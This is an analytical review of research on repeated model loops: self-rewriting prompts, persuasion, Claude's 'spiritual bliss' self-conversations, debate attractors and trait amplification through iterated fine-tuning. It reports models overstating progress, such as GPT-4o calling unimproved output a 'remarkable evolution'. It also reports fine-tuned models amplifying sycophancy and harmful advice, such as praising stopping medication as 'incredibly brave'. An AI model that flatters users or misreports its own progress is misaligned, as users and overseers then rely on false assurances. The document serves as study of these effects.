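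p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and someone then converts p to a whole number from 1 to 10 by rounding 1 + 9p.

| Round | z | p | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.971 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.996 | 10 |

The rating stops moving after round 3. The probability keeps rising, but its distance from 1 shrinks to about 0.4 of its previous size each round. Fitting the recurrence to these probabilities would give an s of about 0.4 and an attractor at 1, even though the underlying property has an s of 1 and no attractor.

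If the evaluator reports exact probabilities, we can reverse the conversion with z = ln( p / (1 − p) ) and recover the steady rise, but we can't recover it if every reported score is 10.

A rating at the top of its scale isn't always misleading. The Gemini judge that scored ten of Wu and colleagues' final abstracts gave them an average of 5.0 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and scientific style, so all ten had perfect scores on all three. The text had also stopped changing, apart from tiny edits. But we can't use these scores to tell whether one final version was better than another.

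Scales for emotional language have the same problem. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rates how much more heated a reply to a distressed person is than the person's message. "That sounds frustrating" scores 1, and "That's absolutely disgusting behavior" scores 4, the maximum. A loop that reached 4 in its third round could become much more heated without any change in the score. One solution would be to rate each version against the one before it. A run of 3s would then mean that the text was still escalating, however extreme it already was.

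Comparing only neighbouring versions can overstate novelty, because a loop can change completely in every round and still return to earlier ideas. When Gemini 3 Pro tried to make itself happier, neighbouring prompts mostly had a Jaccard similarity below 0.35. It gave itself a different persona each time and explained what was wrong with the last one. For instance, it replaced the Weaver with the Gardener because a tapestry "does not grow". But over 20 versions of one run, the Weaver appeared three times and the Gardener (or a close variant) four times.

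Javaji and colleagues use a stricter count of new phrases, which compares each round with all earlier ones. When the models were told to be novel, Claude's share of new phrases fell from 93% in round 2 to 84% in round 12, while Llama's fell from 74% to 8%. But this count doesn't distinguish new ideas from old ones in new words, and by the end Claude was writing a string of similar jokes about the ocean.

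### Whether the later versions were better

Models in a loop generally report that they are making progress. In Xu and colleagues' translation loops, scores rose but quality did not, and GPT-4o called its change of labels in version 50 a "remarkable evolution". Stroganov searched 631 notes that the models wrote during the "better" runs and found none that mentioned that an apparent improvement might be random variation. No model repeated a test to check.

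Stroganov audited a sample of edits from the "better" runs to see whether they had improved anything. For each edit, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. It saw each pair in both orders, and a prompt won only if the model chose its answer both times. The audit made 76 comparisons across five models, excluding Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available.

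In 16 of these comparisons, the old prompt was the empty one that every run started from. The model's first prompt beat the empty prompt nine times and lost five times, with no clear winner in the other two. Claude Opus accounted for five of the nine wins.

The other 60 comparisons tested later edits:

| Model | New version better | Old version better | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
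| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 40 |

Later versions were not detectably better than the ones they replaced, and GPT-5.1's may have been worse. Its prompts in these runs grew from about 800 to 2,400 words, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers from the old prompt. But a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time even if neither version were better.

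GPT-4o's row is the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o never chose the same answer in both orders. Random guessing would have done so about half the time, so GPT-4o was almost certainly choosing by position. The answers may have been practically identical, or GPT-4o may not be a good enough judge to tell them apart.

The audit also compared only neighbouring versions. A small gain in each round could go undetected every time and still add up over 100 rounds. Comparing version 1 with version 100 would have tested this. Every judge was the same model that had written the prompts, so the audit can show whether a model detects a difference in its own answers, but not whether a person would find the later answers more useful.

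Repeated prompting can also widen the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Krishna and colleagues tracked this gap, called calibration error. It jumped when they asked "Are you sure?" and changed much less when they repeated the question.

### Stated values

The values named in the system prompts were more stable than the wording around them. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and usually in the first version. GPT-4o rarely used the word "honest", but it wrote about being accurate and transparent, which Stroganov counted as the same value.

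A keyword search checked each version of the prompt for four groups of values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and the admission of uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, the next version dropped at least one group that had been in the prompt. The Claude models tended to lose values because they were shortening the text. GPT-4o and Gemini added and removed values at about the same rate, so their lists changed without getting longer.

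A model may still hold a value that its prompt no longer mentions. Sonnet's eight-word prompt doesn't mention helping anyone, but Sonnet was still trained to be helpful. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. In the loop, the models seem mostly to have written down values they already had.

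A prompt can also keep the word "honest" while the model's behaviour changes. The study measured the text of the prompts and did not test whether the models became more or less honest.

The broader keyword search also had a ceiling effect. It had only 14 groups of values, and the models' answers without a prompt typically covered 11 to 13 of them, so the search could detect a lost value but had almost no room to show an increase. The number of separate commitments can keep rising even when the number of broad categories doesn't, as Grok-4's expanding lists show.

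### Persuasiveness

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a model rewrite a message for many rounds and then tested the versions on people. Such a test is needed to find out whether repeated rewriting makes a message more persuasive.

The closest study is *Vibe Interventions* (2026), in which people used a model to create an intervention meant to change their own behaviour, and some could revise it repeatedly. The revisions improved none of the measured outcomes, and people who could revise reported more mental effort. Those who revised more often were less satisfied with the result and felt less ownership of it. That link doesn't prove that revising did harm, because people who disliked the first version had more reason to keep revising. Since the participants chose what to change, the study tested their requests as much as the model's rewriting.

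Another near match replaces the audience with a model. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved instructions for debating over 20 generations, selecting those that won. As Reedi describes the set-up in a bachelor's thesis, two models debated a question and a third chose the winner. The instructions competed for Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player who is d points ahead should win with probability

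1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 76% of the time. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they avoid the ceiling of a 10-point scale. But they measure only how a debater does against its current rivals, before this particular judge. A strategy's rating could rise for 20 generations because it exploits the judge's weaknesses, and its arguments might not impress human readers.

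A single rewrite can make a text sound more persuasive. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), all five models could strengthen or weaken persuasive language on request, as scored by a program trained to predict it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes work in which asking a model to be more or less persuasive noticeably changed the length and persuasiveness of its messages. These results don't show that a fifth request would add about as much as the first.

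Repeated rewriting could instead make a message less persuasive. The survey also cites an experiment in which a model's persuasive effect fell by more than half when it had to argue without facts or evidence. Repeated rewriting can erode facts, as the translated news story about the lorry driver showed. If each round replaces some evidence with stronger adjectives, the message could convince fewer people even as it sounds more forceful.

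Large experiments with human readers don't settle the question, because they vary other things. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 US adults and found that gains in persuasiveness shrank as models got bigger. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show what happens when one model rewrites a message repeatedly. The messages also had to be 150 to 250 words long, which rules out the growth in length that repeated rewriting often produces.

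Conversations also differ from rewriting loops, though both have many rounds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. In a conversation, however, each reply gives the model information about what the person doubts, which it doesn't get when rewriting its own message. The advantage of conversation is also uncertain, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the two formats, though it had only eight results for single messages and four for conversations.

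More exposure to a model doesn't always make it more convincing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasiveness declined over successive interactions. Effects also fade with time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but 5 to 10 months later the shift was only 1.9 points. A small advantage for the tenth version over the first might not last long enough to matter.

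The missing experiment would be simple to design. A model could rewrite a few dozen messages ten times each. Each participant would state an opinion after reading one randomly chosen version or, to provide a baseline, after reading nothing. Measuring opinions would be better than asking which message seems more persuasive, because readers may admire a message without changing their minds. Gullison and Fu (2025) asked people to make that comparison between pairs of vaccination messages in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*. A second set of rewrites with a fixed word limit would separate the effect of better arguments from that of longer texts.

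The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the tenth version shifts them one point more than the first. The experiment would need about 9,800 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

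## Whether the model, the instruction or the memory decides where a loop ends

Most of the loops described so far had a task, even if it was only to improve a text. When two copies of a model talk freely to each other, nobody asks for more of anything, yet the conversation can still drift a long way. The best-known example is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model behaved in tests. It describes conversations that kept moving towards a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

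### The bliss pattern

The researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them only minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". They counted the words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. The system card gives no percentage for this spiritual phase, and the 90–100% figure applies only to talk of consciousness.

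The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, an average of 96 times in each, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji averages are less reliable. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation accounted for 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses, and only 16.5% of conversations used it at all.

The pattern also depended on whether the copies could end the conversation. When they could stop at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish describe a similar sequence, in which the copies finish their topic, express gratitude for the discussion, and then drift into bliss. Part of the pattern may therefore come from making a conversation continue after it has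 reached a natural end.

Giving Claude a specific task made the pattern rarer but did not eliminate it. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a role or a job, about 13% of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended in lines resembling Zen verse.

### How a slight tendency could build up

Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the character that best fits this description may be "kind of a hippie", with a slight leaning towards spiritual topics. The leaning is too weak to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, but when two copies of Claude talk to each other with nothing else to discuss, each reply can be slightly more spiritual than the last.

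A small tendency in each reply would be enough for this explanation, as the recurrence from the first section shows. Let x be how spiritual a message is, and suppose each reply is 10% more spiritual than the message it answers (a = 0 and s = 1.1). If x starts at 1, it reaches about 1.9 after seven replies and 17 after 30. The tendency would be hard to detect in one reply, and a conversation that ended after seven turns would show little of it.

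However, a loop that settles can look much the same. With a = 1 and s = 0.9, x also starts at 1 and rises, reaching 5.7 after seven replies and 9.6 after 30, but it can never pass 10. To distinguish the two, researchers could give the model a message that is already more spiritual than this limit. If x is 15, the amplifying loop returns 16.5 and the settling one returns 14.5. They could run this test by cutting real conversations at different points, replacing the last message with a more or less spiritual one, and scoring the reply.

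Changing the partner would be another test. If model A multiplies x by 1.1 and model B multiplies it by 0.8, each full exchange multiplies it by 0.88, so the spiritual language fades. If this explanation is right, two copies of Claude should reach bliss more reliably than Claude and a less spiritual partner.

The order of the phases is harder to explain. In the interview, Bowman says that very long conversations go from "really manic" to peaceful and then almost empty, sometimes with many blank turns followed by a single candle emoji. The interviewer, Clara Collier, objects that if each copy exaggerated the other's last message, the conversation should become more and more manic. Fish agrees that simple extrapolation doesn't explain the change, and adds that by the same logic the earlier philosophical discussion should have kept getting deeper.

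The explanation could still hold if several properties grew at different speeds, with brevity eventually overtaking excitement. But a theory with enough properties can fit almost any sequence, so anyone proposing it would have to name the properties in advance. It also doesn't explain why this tendency prevails over others. Fish expected conversations between copies to go to some extreme, but didn't expect nearly all of them to go to the same one.

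A LessWrong forum post, *The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum*, proposes instead that the conversations move towards a point where human inquiry itself tends to end. It predicts that the text should become steadily more predictable, word by word, and that the conversations should form a measurable cluster in embedding space. Both predictions are testable, but they may not distinguish between the two theories, because conversations that amplified a spiritual tendency until they repeated the same few phrases would also become predictable and cluster together.

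### Debates between different models

If the bliss pattern comes from Claude's character, other models' conversations should end differently. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go. These debates lasted 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some were between two copies of the same model, and others were between different models. An eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for ten turns at a time.

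The researchers turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that a debate about zoos and one about taxes could be compared. They then asked whether each model's debates with itself ended in a region of their own. Their separation score for model A is

score = average squared distance from A's end points to those of the nearest other model, B ÷ spread of A's end points

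where the spread is the average squared distance of A's end points from their centre. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that each model has a separate region.

But no model could have scored below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points is the sum of both spreads and the squared distance between their centres, so

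score = 1 + ( spread of B + squared distance between the centres ) ÷ spread of A

Suppose models A and B each have two end points on a line, at −1 and +1. Their regions are identical, each with a spread of 1. The squared distances from A's points to B's are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the score is 2. Four of the eight models (Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below 2. Their nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose end points were much closer together, and their regions may well overlap with its region.

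Some evidence still supports the conclusion that models differ. The squared distance between the centres for Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.078, roughly seven times what chance would produce if both models shared a centre. Debates on the same topic also started close together and then moved apart depending on the model. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of these debates with new random seeds, the debates ended in similar places.

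These regions are broad. For five of the eight models, debates on different topics were further apart at the end than after the first turn, even with the topic averages removed. The loops did not converge on a single point or a narrow pattern, so the term "attractor" applies only loosely to these regions.

In a control condition, both copies received the neutral role of "discussant", and the models still went to different regions, so the debate roles did not cause the differences. The models also settled on different opinions, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the statements and Claude Haiku 4.5 somewhat opposed. Their opinions did not become steadily more extreme, which counts against the idea that two copies always strengthen any tendency they share.

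### Unequal influence between partners

The mixed debates paired two models with different tendencies. Ko and Geiping measured the pull on each model, which is how far it moved from where it ended when debating a copy of itself towards where its partner ended when debating its own copy. A pull of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner's endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it moved the whole way.

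Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, while Gemini Flash had 0.54 and Nemotron 0.59. Haiku generally moved its partners more than they moved it, although it and Qwen 3.5 moved each other nearly equally. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, at 0.67, but it appears only with GPT-4o mini in the published pairs, so other partners may move it less.

On average, the partners ended 24% closer together than their separate debates had. Results ranged from 68% closer for the two small GPT models to slightly further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Models also moved in directions unrelated to the partner, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two end points. Some of this movement is ordinary variation between debates, but it means a mixed conversation is not just an average of its two partners.

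The influence also showed in the text. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for traits such as flattery and "meta-commentary", meaning remarks about the conversation itself. Haiku scored 0.33 for meta-commentary and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. Haiku's partners made more such remarks with Haiku than when they talked to copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 had the strongest influence on their partners' flattery.

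A partner can therefore pass on a tendency, which must be true if the accumulation theory is right. But the debates don't show whether two copies of Haiku keep increasing each other's meta-commentary, because the published averages combine all 20 turns.

### Which newer models reach the spiritual phases

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models in free conversation, rather than giving them something to argue about as the debates did. The same prompt told both copies of each model that they were AI agents in a dialogue, with "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction that calls to you". Each conversation opened with "Hello!" and ran for 60 messages.

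Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the messages into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and communication by symbols. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself reached these two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in the earlier phases.

Since every model received the same prompt, the difference between the two groups must come mainly from the models. The pattern isn't specific to Anthropic's training, because three of the four models that reached it come from other companies. Haiku mostly avoided it, so it doesn't apply to every Claude model either. But phrases in the prompt such as "calls to you" may encourage spiritual language, so the experiment can't show that these four models would reach bliss under every open-ended prompt. Also, a single judge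 assigned the phases, and each model had only five conversations in the main comparison.

The researchers also tested how the models answered hazardous requests after these conversations. Safe answers increased more after conversations that reached the spiritual phases than after those that didn't, but the two groups of conversations came mostly from different models, which may explain the difference. With DeepSeek, a conversation about arithmetic also led to safer answers, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the increase.

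Anthropic's later models give a closer comparison, since one company tested them all in the same way. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of results from the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The most common topics differed:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
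| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Opus 4's 35% and the earlier 90–100% probably count different things, since a conversation can explore consciousness without having it as its main topic. According to *Section 7*, a companion summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of commentary about the conversation itself, not in bliss or strings of emoji.

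Haiku 4.5 provides the best evidence that a model can carry a tendency from one setting to another. It commented on the conversation unusually often in the debates, and the conversation was also its most common topic when it talked freely, even though the two settings used different instructions and ways of measuring.

### What the instruction can change

The instruction can matter as much. Tacheny's two loops used the same small model and starting sentence, yet one stayed near its topic and the other left it within a few rounds. In the telephone game, too, the models' own tendencies had more influence when the task was freer. Bowman says that prompts can steer Claude away from bliss, but not necessarily to where the experimenter wants. When Bowman wrote prompts meant to elicit the dark prophecies that other people's Claude conversations had produced, the result was mostly bliss.

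*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) tested an instruction that might lead models towards similar language. The researchers told the model to "focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model replied, they asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience" in the interaction. Another model judged whether the answer clearly reported experience.

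Three control conditions ended with the same question. In the history control, the model first wrote about the Roman Empire, with an instruction to keep building on its previous output. In the concept control, it generated ideas about consciousness. The last control had only the question. Each of seven models did 50 trials per condition, and the table shows how many of the answers reported experience:

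| Model | Question only | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Focus on focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

In six of the models, whether the reports appeared depended almost entirely on the instruction. Neither the topic of consciousness nor an instruction to build on earlier output was enough to produce them. Different wordings of the self-referential prompt gave similar results.

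Opus 4, the model with the original bliss pattern, was the exception. It reported experience in every trial even when it received only the question, so the instruction could not increase the rate. Asking it for ideas about consciousness lowered the rate to 22%. Berg and colleagues suggest that the explicit topic triggered a disclaimer that Claude had learned in training.

In this experiment, each model replied once to an instruction that mentions a feedback loop, then answered one question. The experimenters did not feed its output back for another round, so this is not a loop in the sense used here. The results show that a single instruction can lead six models to produce a kind of text that they otherwise avoid, but they can't show whether reports of experience grow with repetition.

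The researchers also describe the result as a shared attractor, because models from three companies used similar language. They asked each model for five adjectives describing its current state and compared the embeddings of the answers. The average cosine similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt and 0.628 after the history task. That difference is small, and the test overstated its statistical significance by treating 9,591 pairs as independent observations when they came from only 139 answers.

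The results are texts that a judge classified as reports of experience. They don't establish that a model has experiences, because such text could have several causes. The prompt resembles a meditation instruction, so a model may continue in the style of the meditation writing in its training data. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models could draw on human descriptions of inner life. A useful extra control would ask the model to focus on a candle flame, which would keep the meditative style but remove the self-reference.

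The researchers tried to rule out role-play by weakening or strengthening features inside Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play, then asking the model whether it was conscious. Its answer was yes in 96% of trials when the features were weakened and 16% when they were strengthened. This is evidence against the idea that the model was simply acting a part, but the answers could still be learned text that doesn't depend on those features. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether Claude's expressions of joy or distress have any connection to experience.

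### How much history the loop keeps

Kaplanski varied how much of the record the models could see, which neither the free conversations nor the debates did. The loops ran for 30 steps and mostly used GPT-4o-mini. To measure their stability, Kaplanski inserted a block of outside text partway through a run and checked where the run finished.

Even with the model, the instruction and the memory all fixed, about 35% of the pairs of runs ended in different groups of texts. This stochastic floor limits how much any of the three can explain.

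To count as a lasting departure, a run had to leave its group when the text was inserted and still be outside it at the end. In append loops, the rate of such departures depended on how much history the loop kept:

| What the loop kept | Inserted text | Lasting departures |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | about 36% |
| Full history | 400 tokens | about 50% |
| Full history | 1,500 tokens or more | 75–80% |

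The same amount of inserted text had a more lasting effect when the loop kept everything. With the shorter memory, the insertion dropped out of the record within 10 to 15 steps, and after that it could affect the run only through what the model had already written in response. The 36% is close to the stochastic floor by coincidence, since it compares a run with its own earlier position, while the floor compares two separate runs.

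A short memory can drop corrections from a loop's record as well as disturbances, so it doesn't necessarily make the loop more reliable. If a user reminds a drifting assistant of the original task, for example, that reminder eventually disappears too.

Replace loops seemed far easier to redirect mostly because their update rule overwrote the previous output with the inserted text, which moved the loop by definition. When the model saw the inserted text for one step but its own reply became the next input, only 12–32% of runs ended in a different group.

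The results also depended on what counted as the end of a run. Kaplanski's stricter measure required a run to finish in the same group it had entered just after the insertion. With the shorter memory, about 16% of runs met this standard when judged by the last 4,000 characters of the record, and up to 27% when judged by the final reply alone. A record changes more slowly than a single reply, so measuring the whole record can make a loop look more stable than its latest output is.

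The experiment used only two small models from one company, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. It measured whether a disturbance lasts, not where an undisturbed loop goes. Memory could be essential to the bliss pattern, because each copy's input includes the spiritual turns that came before, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Weighing the three influences

The evidence is strongest for the model and the instruction, and they can't be ranked separately from each other. Two rows of Berg and colleagues' table show why:

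| | Question only | Focus on focus | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Difference between the models | 100 points | 0 points | |

The choice of model determines the result when only the question is given, but has no effect with the self-referential instruction. Testing only GPT-4o would therefore suggest that the instruction decides the result, while testing only Opus 4 would suggest that it doesn't matter.

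The model's own tendencies may matter most when the instruction is open-ended. That would explain why Opus 4 reached bliss in most free conversations but in only about 13% of the safety tests. The comparison is imperfect because the safety tests also changed the partner and the number of turns.

In Kaplanski's experiment, memory affected how long an event continued to influence the loop, but there is little evidence that it determines where the loop ends. The option to stop deserves as much attention as memory, since it was enough to prevent the spiritual phase in most of Opus 4's conversations without any change to the model.

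An experiment could separate the effects of the model, the instruction and the memory by testing every combination of them. It could use one model that usually reaches the spiritual phases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one that doesn't, such as Grok 4.3. Each would talk to a copy of itself under two instructions, one open-ended and one with a specific task. The models would see the full history in half of the conversations and only the last few messages in the other half. All the conversations would have the same length, with no option to stop early, and the judges would not know which condition a text came from.

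This gives eight conditions. If the model decides the ending, its conversations should end in similar ways under both instructions and both kinds of memory. If the build-up depends on the full history, the spiritual phases should become rarer when the copies see only recent messages. A further set of conversations between the two models would test whether a calmer partner stops the build-up.

Five conversations per condition would be too few. The experiment would need about 170 per condition, or nearly 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 50% in how often conversations reach a given ending.

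## Whether amplification passes into trained models and search results

A loop can also run outside a single session. Suppose the bicycle-lane writer publishes the fifth version of the paragraph online. A company may later collect that page as training data for a new model, or a chatbot's search tool may find it and add it to the chatbot's input. Either way, model output becomes model input, perhaps months later and mixed with other people's text. Training makes any drift part of the new model, whereas search leaves the model unchanged and has an effect only as long as searches keep returning the page.

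### Seven implanted traits

The most direct test of amplification through training is the May 2026 study by Roe and colleagues, who followed seven implanted traits through repeated fine-tuning. The traits were a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a habit of giving harmful advice ("misalignment"). In a typical example of sycophancy, a user has replaced all their books with rocks and the model calls it a "genius move".

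The researchers used three training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to reproduce example answers. In each cycle, the latest model answered questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the next model trained on those answers.
- **Synthetic-document training** uses free text instead of answers. The latest model continued openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next one trained on the resulting documents. This imitates the way generated web pages enter training data. It covered only bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism, because the other traits were hard to define for documents.
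- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers to the same question, one of them marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the other.

With the first two methods, each cycle normally restarted from the original model.

### Copying rarely strengthens a trait

Only 12 of the 270 synthetic-document trials showed amplification (a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later): five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. In the rest, the trait mostly faded or stayed about the same. The study's title describes this as "mostly idempotent". In mathematics, an idempotent operation changes nothing further when repeated.

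The 4% rate probably understates how often a trait grows when it has room to. The researchers varied the number of seed examples so that the traits began at different strengths. Some began above 80 out of 100, and a model that starts at 86 can't gain 15 points because the scale stops at 100.

When amplification occurred, small changes in the amount of data could remove it. In one supervised fine-tuning setup, the lucky trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40 generated answers. When the first model had trained on 26 examples, the trait faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger amounts of data made traits more stable but not stronger. In one test, bliss persisted for 20 cycles without growing.

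Roe and colleagues also repeated supervised fine-tuning setups with new random seeds. Most of these setups had amplified a trait before. When the researchers kept the first model with the trait and reran only the later cycles, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, only 1 of 170 runs amplified the trait.

The second result is weaker evidence about growth than it seems. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples were just enough to push the trait score past 5, and 16 were enough to push it past 40. The margin was so narrow that a retrained first model often lacked the trait altogether, so later cycles had nothing to amplify. The 25% rate is a better guide to what happens once a model has the trait, although the researchers chose the setups behind it largely because those setups had already amplified once.

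### Why preference training is different

Supervised fine-tuning has a target, because the model fits its examples best when it shows the trait as strongly as they do. DPO has only a direction. For one pair of answers, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ( β·m )

m = log( P(better) / P₀(better) ) − log( P(worse) / P₀(worse) )

P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability that it gave that answer before the cycle began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose a cycle doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. Then m is log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. A larger m would reduce the loss further, but never to zero.

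Amplification also depends on which model each cycle starts from. In the main DPO experiment, each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model and also took P₀ from it, so training held the model close to that one rather than to the original. If each cycle made a superstitious answer four times as likely relative to a plain one, five cycles would make it 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio would rise by the same amount each cycle, which is growth with s = 1 in the recurrence from the first section. If every cycle instead restarted from the original model and had the same effect, the answer would still be only four times as likely after five cycles.

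Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in repeated cycles, always marking the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. The lucky and bliss traits grew under most settings, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each cycle restarted from the original model, amplification mostly vanished. It persisted only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

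The traits grew reliably only when training both continued from the previous model and kept rewarding its latest answers over earlier ones. When the researchers continued training from the previous model on synthetic documents instead, they found no significant amplification.

In these experiments, the procedure always favoured the newer answer, so no person expressed a preference. The experiments show what can happen if a preference never weakens, but real users might tire of a chatbot that finds good fortune in everything.

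### Whether incoherence limits amplification

Some of the amplified models became too incoherent to be useful. In one supervised fine-tuning run, the lucky score almost reached its maximum, but by then the answers were mostly strings of emojis associated with luck. Hopeless models repeated "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and a misaligned one wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a "natural shield" against extreme amplification, because a model that can no longer write sensibly is a limited threat.

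Sycophancy is a clear counterexample. When it amplified, the model's answers became formulaic but stayed fluent. The model told users who planned to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils that this was "incredibly brave", and it didn't advise against it. Someone who saw only one such answer would have little reason to suspect that the model was broken.

Continued DPO weakens the claim further, as the researchers acknowledge. Coherence scores usually stayed high while the traits grew. The models' word choices also became less predictable at first, so the models had not just got stuck on a few phrases. Sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle, which a developer could notice, but the text was still readable.

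A loop can continue even after its outputs become incoherent, because the next model can train on emojis as easily as on sentences. Incoherence protects people only if someone checks the outputs and discards the model. A moderate rise in flattery might pass such a check, so this protection at best limits extreme cases.

### Biases the model already had

The lucky trait came from a few dozen examples, whereas many biases are already present in the original model. This difference could matter when each cycle restarts from that model. In iterated-learning theory, a chain of learners drifts towards the tendencies they all share. Models that restart from the same original share its biases but not a trait added later, so under this theory the added trait would fade and the original biases would remain.

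Earlier studies did find biases growing across model generations. Roe and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who proved that repeated training amplifies biases in a model's prior if the model learns in a Bayesian way, and tested this with a bias towards longer answers. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which another team led by Wang, unrelated to the paraphrasing study, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own political documents and found that the model's political bias increased.

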